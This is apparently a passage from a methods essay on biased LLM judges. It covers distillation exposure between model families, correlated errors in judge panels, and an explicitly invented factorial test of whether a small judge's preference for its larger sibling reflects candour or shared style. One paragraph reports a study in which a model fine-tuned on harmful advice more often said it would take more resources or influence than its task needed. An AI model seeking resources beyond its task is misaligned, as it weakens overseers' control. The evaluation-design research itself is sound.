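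AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, including cases of Qwen models trained with OpenAI output. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and built 10,750 bilingual examples to train Qwen2.5-72B further. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. These papers show exposure only in the models they describe, which are not necessarily the ones Alibaba released to the public.

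The larger claims are contested. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. They alleged, for example, that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Later that month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

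The Chinese government rejected the advisory. A foreign ministry spokesperson called on the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless but also defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the US (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run *Global Times*, 2026). Neither reply shows which models learned from which, because people can defend a technique whether or not they use it.

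The dispute over Kimi K3 had begun in July, when a White House adviser made a similar accusation. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several AI experts objected to the lack of evidence. A Moonshot employee mocked the accusation, pointing out that Fable 5 became public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15. The dates make it very unlikely that public access to Fable 5 contributed to K3's pre-training, but they do not rule out a late round of fine-tuning, which can take days and could be enough to change a model's style. Desai and colleagues' finding that strong judges mistake K3's writing for Claude's fits the accusation, but K3 could also have picked up that style from older Claude models or from the web.

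Dates also limit what a researcher can conclude from the advisory. It lists the models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. Some entries may refer to later versions of V3, but the list is not a reliable record of what the original R1 was trained on. The advisory also dates Alibaba's use of Claude and GPT-5 to late 2025. Even if that date is accurate, this use does not affect a Qwen3-8B judge, because Alibaba released that model in spring 2025.

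It is often safest to label a control judge's exposure "unknown". Using an exposed control understates the effect of exposure. If exposure adds 15 points to the small judge's rate and 10 points to the control's, comparing them shows a difference of only 5 points. A judge from another family that was finished before the large model existed is a better choice, though it may have learned the style of earlier models. A model with open training data is better still, if it judges well enough.

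### Panels of judges

Some researchers deal with relatedness by keeping related models out of particular roles. In *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained models to rank children's stories by how well they reflected a given culture. One judge supplied the training scores. A second judge, from a different model family, supplied only the final evaluation scores, which the researchers never used to tune prompts, choose settings or decide when to stop training.

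Using the final judge for no other decision prevents a ranking model from earning a high score merely by learning its evaluator's preferences. This rule separates the two judges, but it does not address a small judge's exposure to another model's text. A final judge trained on text from the model that wrote the stories could still favour that model's style. The rule is still useful in the matched-training experiment, where a researcher might otherwise choose the training run that gives the most striking verdicts.

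*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) averages the scores of judges from different companies and can drop any judge that shares a company with the model under test. Dropping those judges changed no ranking and moved no model's score by more than 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. But in one test the three models scored 0.963, 0.921 and 0.843, so shifts of that size could not have changed the order. In another, on clinical reasoning, the top two models were 0.009 apart, and a similar shift could have determined which ranked first.

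They also measured family preference directly, in tests where GPT-4o mini was both judge and candidate. They calculated how much more it favoured its own family's candidate over a rival than the other companies' judges did. The difference was +0.04 on clinical reasoning and −0.04 on both legal analysis and drug interactions. They conclude that no systematic effect remained. However, each test had only 40 questions, and the interval for clinical reasoning reached 0.08, so a moderate preference is still possible.

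CoEval can also give more weight to judges that agree with the rest of the panel. This worked well against judges that made unrelated mistakes. When Apartsin and Aperstein added six judges that scored at random to four working ones, the weighted scores stayed about as accurate as before. But when they added five judges that all shared the same error, those judges outnumbered the four working ones, received all the weight and reversed the ranking. The same could happen if most of a panel had trained on the large model's text, because the unexposed judges would then look like the unreliable ones.

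Apartsin and Aperstein rely on different companies' models making different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested that assumption with nine judges from seven families. On 1,000 pairs of sentences, each judge decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

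n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ̄],

where k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The average was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. If further judges had the same correlation, no panel of any size could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation where the same judges made independent errors, the majority was right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases.

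Choosing judges from different families hardly helped. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between judges from the same company and 0.39 on average between judges from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.9 votes. Family mattered more when the judges chose between two answers to a prompt. In that task, the difference between same-family and cross-family correlations rose from 0.05 to 0.11, but the nine judges were still worth only 2.0 votes.

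These correlations make agreement across companies weaker evidence than it appears. If five judges from five families all favour the large model and their errors correlate at 0.39, their agreement counts as about two independent votes. The correlations do not show that the judges had trained on one another's output, since the judges may have learned similar mistakes from similar data. The main task also used short sentences, which leave little room for a chatbot's style.

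Kohli estimates that ten human raters would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the three datasets of this kind. That estimate is probably too high, because the raters' own majority defined the correct answer and the calculation treated them as interchangeable. Raters who share a background or use the same chatbot may make more of the same mistakes. A larger panel of any kind would not show whether exposure caused the small judge's verdicts unless the researcher knew which members had trained on the large model's text.

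## How would a full test be designed and read?

A full test would combine the prepared texts and the matched copies of a judge from the last two sections, so that candour, source and exposure vary separately. No published study appears to have done this with a small judge and its larger sibling, so the results in the worked example below are invented. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) used part of this design. It had every judge score every essay several times, following a preregistered plan.

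### Eight cells

The judges in the example are copies of one small open model. The exposed copies trained on the larger sibling's answers, and the unexposed copies trained on human answers to the same prompts. The sibling and the rival each supply a candid and an evasive answer to every test question. Two kinds of judge, two sources and two levels of candour make eight cells.

In each judgment, a judge compares one of the prepared answers with a *reference answer* to the same question and picks the more candid one. A person writes the reference answer and includes about half of the unwelcome facts, so it should usually lose to candid answers and beat evasive ones. The outcome is how often the judge picks the prepared answer.

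Both kinds of copy also judge the original pairs, in which the small judge picked its sibling's answer 80% of the time. The prepared answers can show what influences the judges, but not how candid the sibling is when nobody tells it what to disclose.

### The regression

The researcher fits

P(pick) = β₀ + β_C C + β_S S + β_E E + β_SE SE + β_CS CS + β_CE CE + β_CSE CSE,

where C is ½ for a candid answer and −½ for an evasive one, S is 1 for the sibling's answers and 0 for the rival's, and E is 1 for exposed judges and 0 for unexposed ones. With this coding, β₀ is the unexposed judges' average pick rate for the rival's answers, and the other terms have the following meanings.

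| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| β_C | Effect of candour on unexposed judges reading the rival's answers |
| β_S | Extra support for the sibling's answers from unexposed judges |
| β_E | Effect of exposure on support for the rival's answers |
| β_SE | Extra support for the sibling's answers that comes with exposure |
| β_CS | Change in candour's effect when the sibling wrote the answer |
| β_CE | Change in candour's effect when the judge is exposed |
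| β_CSE | Further change in candour's effect when both are true |

The confound is β_SE, the exposure-by-source term. It equals a difference in differences,

[P(exposed, sibling) − P(exposed, rival)] − [P(unexposed, sibling) − P(unexposed, rival)],

where each rate is an average over candid and evasive answers.

Simply comparing exposed judges with unexposed ones would be misleading, because the two groups may also differ in how they treat both models' answers. For example, the unexposed copies were trained on human answers, so they may favour the human-written reference over either model's answer. Judges that are not copies of one model can differ much more. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that switching the judge model changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points. A difference that affects both sources equally cancels out of β_SE.

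The verdicts are evidence of candour only if β_C, which measures candour's effect where neither exposure nor the sibling's style can contribute to it, is clearly positive. An average of candour's effect over all eight cells is not a substitute. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a historical review, quotes a similar warning that a trial testing two treatments at once gives a biased estimate of what either does alone if the treatments interact.

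Leaving candour out of the regression could also hide a bias, just as a biased judge from a weak model family can look fair when quality is left out. Spiliopoulou and colleagues avoid that problem by measuring quality independently of the judge. In this test, the researcher sets the level of candour and has people check it.

### Three possible results

All figures in the next three tables are invented percentages. The first four columns of figures show how often judges picked each kind of prepared answer over the reference, and the last shows how often they picked the sibling over the rival in the original pairs.

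In the first table, exposure explains the finding.

| Judges | Sibling, candid | Sibling, evasive | Rival, candid | Rival, evasive | Original pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 90 | 64 | 70 | 30 | 80 |
| Unexposed | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 50 |

The difference in differences is (77 − 50) − (50 − 50) = 27 points. The unexposed judges respond strongly to candour (β_C is 40 points), but they pick the sibling in only half of the original pairs. The researcher should conclude that exposure produced the sibling's lead and withdraw the claim that the sibling is more candid than its rival.

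Candour appears to matter less to exposed judges when they read their sibling's answers (26 points instead of 40), mostly because rates cannot rise above 100%. Exposure multiplies the odds of a pick by about four for both candid and evasive answers, so a regression on log-odds would show almost no drop in the effect of candour. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, recommends a model of this kind, the generalized linear mixed model. This model also allows for differences between questions and can estimate how results would carry over to similar questions outside the test.

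In the second table, candour explains the finding.

| Judges | Sibling, candid | Sibling, evasive | Rival, candid | Rival, evasive | Original pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 72 | 32 | 72 | 32 | 80 |
| Unexposed | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 80 |

Exposure raises every rate by 2 points regardless of source, so the difference in differences is (52 − 52) − (50 − 50) = 0. Candour adds 40 points everywhere. The 80% now supports the claim that the sibling is more candid. Judges may still mistake other differences between the original answers, such as accuracy, for candour, so people should count the unwelcome facts in a sample of those answers.

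If a real test gave an estimate of zero, that estimate would have a margin of error. The researcher can report this as an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval (Kaplan, 2026, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*). With a standard error of 2.5 points, the bound would be 4.1 points on either side of zero. The result would rule out an exposure effect larger than that, but not a smaller one.

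In the third table, both contribute.

| Judges | Sibling, candid | Sibling, evasive | Rival, candid | Rival, evasive | Original pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 86 | 54 | 70 | 30 | 80 |
| Unexposed | 74 | 34 | 70 | 30 | 65 |

The difference in differences is (70 − 50) − (54 − 50) = 16 points. The sibling is probably more candid than its rival, but by less than the exposed judges' verdicts suggest. The researcher should report the unexposed judges' 65% and add that some of this lead comes from style, because these judges favour the sibling's prepared answers by 4 points even when candour is equal. The researcher should not use the exposed judges to check the sibling for evasion, since they pick more than half of its evasive answers over a more candid reference.

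### How many judgments the test needs

Seven points is a reasonable effect to plan for, since it is close to the 6.7-point family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured. Suppose each of the four combinations of judge and source has n independent judgments, half on candid answers and half on evasive ones, with pick rates near 50%. Each rate has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5/n. The variances of the four rates add up, so the standard error of the difference in differences is

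√(4 × 0.25/n) = 1/√n.

For a two-sided test at the 5% level to detect an effect 80% of the time, the effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Therefore

n = (2.80/0.07)² = 1,600,

or 6,400 judgments in all. Larger effects need far fewer. The 27 points in the first table would take about 110 judgments per combination, and the 16 points in the third about 310.

Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta (2025), in *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response*, give general formulas for experiments with yes-or-no outcomes, like this one. They define an interaction as half the difference in differences, so a researcher using their formulas must enter a 7-point difference in differences as 0.035. If the researcher entered 0.07 instead, the formulas would give a total of 1,600 judgments, which would detect the effect only 29% of the time.

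The calculation assumes that judgments are independent, but those on the same question rarely are. A common correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments per question in each combination and ρ is the correlation between them. If 1,600 judgments came from 200 questions and correlated at 0.1, the researcher would need 1.7 times as many, or 2,720. The correction can be much larger. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that it tripled the standard error on a reading test in which many questions shared a passage. Asking the same questions in every combination recovers some of the lost precision, because anything that raises a question's pick rate in all combinations cancels out.

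Adding more questions cannot make up for having too few judges. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) traced 43.8% of the variance in an average safety score to differences between the three judge models, and less than 0.5% to the wording of the prompt. Copies of one model should differ less, but each training run still produces a slightly different model.

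Suppose a copy's preference for its sibling varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one exposed and one unexposed copy, this variation raises the smallest effect the test can reliably detect from 7 points to about 14. Splitting the same total number of judgments across ten copies of each kind lowers it to about 8. The variation between runs may be smaller than 3 points. When Kaplan repeated a fine-tuning run with a different random seed, the model's behaviour shifted by 12.4 points instead of 12.1.

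### Checking the judges

Each judge should see every comparison in both orders. If the verdict changes with the order, each answer gets half a point. The two showings count as one judgment, so 6,400 judgments take 12,800 model calls.

This scoring cancels out a judge's preference for whichever answer comes first, but it also shrinks real preferences. If the unexposed copies follow the order more often than the exposed ones, they can look less biased than they are, just as they would if they guessed more. The researcher should therefore report how often each copy changes its verdict when the order is swapped. Keeping only the consistent verdicts is risky. In Awuni and colleagues' study, doing so raised the measured family preference from 6.7 to 21.1 points, partly because it changed how much each judge contributed.

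Before the main test, every copy should judge pairs of answers by human writers, one plainly candid and one plainly evasive, using the same question wording as in the main test. Under Nik Khah and Bahreini's rule for stories, which can also be used here, a judge passes if it picks the right text in at least 80% of pairs and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above 50%. The researcher should drop any copy that fails, regardless of how it judges the sibling.

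The reasoning setting can also matter. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and then asked the model whether it would take more resources or influence than its task needed. With reasoning off, the model gave the acceptable answer 30.4 points less often than a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the gap was only 1.2 points. Reasoning might hide a judge's bias in the same way. The researcher should use the setting from the original evaluation, then repeat the test with the other one.

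### Fixing the predictions in advance

A researcher who can rerun a judge for a few cents can try many prompts and report only the one that worked. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of one experiment testing whether language models show anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. In Vaccaro's template for registering a plan, researchers record the exact model versions, the full evaluation prompt, the rules for excluding responses, the main analysis and a history of pilot runs.

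The plan should also state the predictions for the candour test. If exposure explains the finding, β_SE will be positive and unexposed judges will pick the sibling in about half of the original pairs. If candour explains it, β_C will be positive, β_SE will be close to zero, and both exposed and unexposed judges will favour the sibling. The plan should say how small β_SE must be to count as close to zero. The test should be two-sided, because some judges are harsher on related models.

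Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose running the final analysis on a model that does not exist when the researcher registers the plan. They looked for set-ups that produced false results on one model and found that about 73% of these failed on the next model released. Researchers who train their own judges can do something similar by developing the procedure on pilot copies, registering it, and only then training the copies for the final test.

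### What one or two controls allow

A researcher who cannot run the full test can still make a narrower claim.

| Control | What the researcher may claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the models' names | The lead does not depend on the names | All effects of style |
| Matching the answers' length | The lead does not depend on length alone | Other effects of style |
| Asking the same judge about an unrelated property | If the lead is just as large, it is not specific to candour | If it is smaller, whether exposure still contributes |
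| Exposed and unexposed copies on the original pairs | How much of the lead depends on the difference in training | Whether the rest is candour or style |
| Prepared answers with the original judge | How much this judge responds to candour and to style | Why it responds to style |

The first two controls are easy to run but support only weak claims. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the judges' self-preference was, if anything, slightly stronger when the models' names were hidden than when they were shown. *Style over Substance* (2026) examined a test in which judges predict which of two descriptions of an emotion is preferred. A simple model given only the descriptions' lengths and sources scored 65.8, while a fine-tuned judge given the text scored 66.5. Restricting the test to descriptions of similar length made little difference.

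The best pair of controls depends on the claim. To show that the sibling is candid, the researcher should give unexposed judges both the prepared answers and the original pairs. If these judges respond to candour, show little preference for the sibling's style and still pick the sibling in most original pairs, the claim has good support, even though the original judge's bias remains unknown. To show that exposure biases a judge, the researcher needs exposed and unexposed copies of the judge and equally candid answers from both sources. This is enough to estimate β_SE, but it does not test whether the sibling is candid.

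A researcher who cannot train models can replace the unexposed copies with a judge that comes from another family and predates the large model. If that judge also favours the large model, the researcher may claim only that the result does not require exposure to this particular model.
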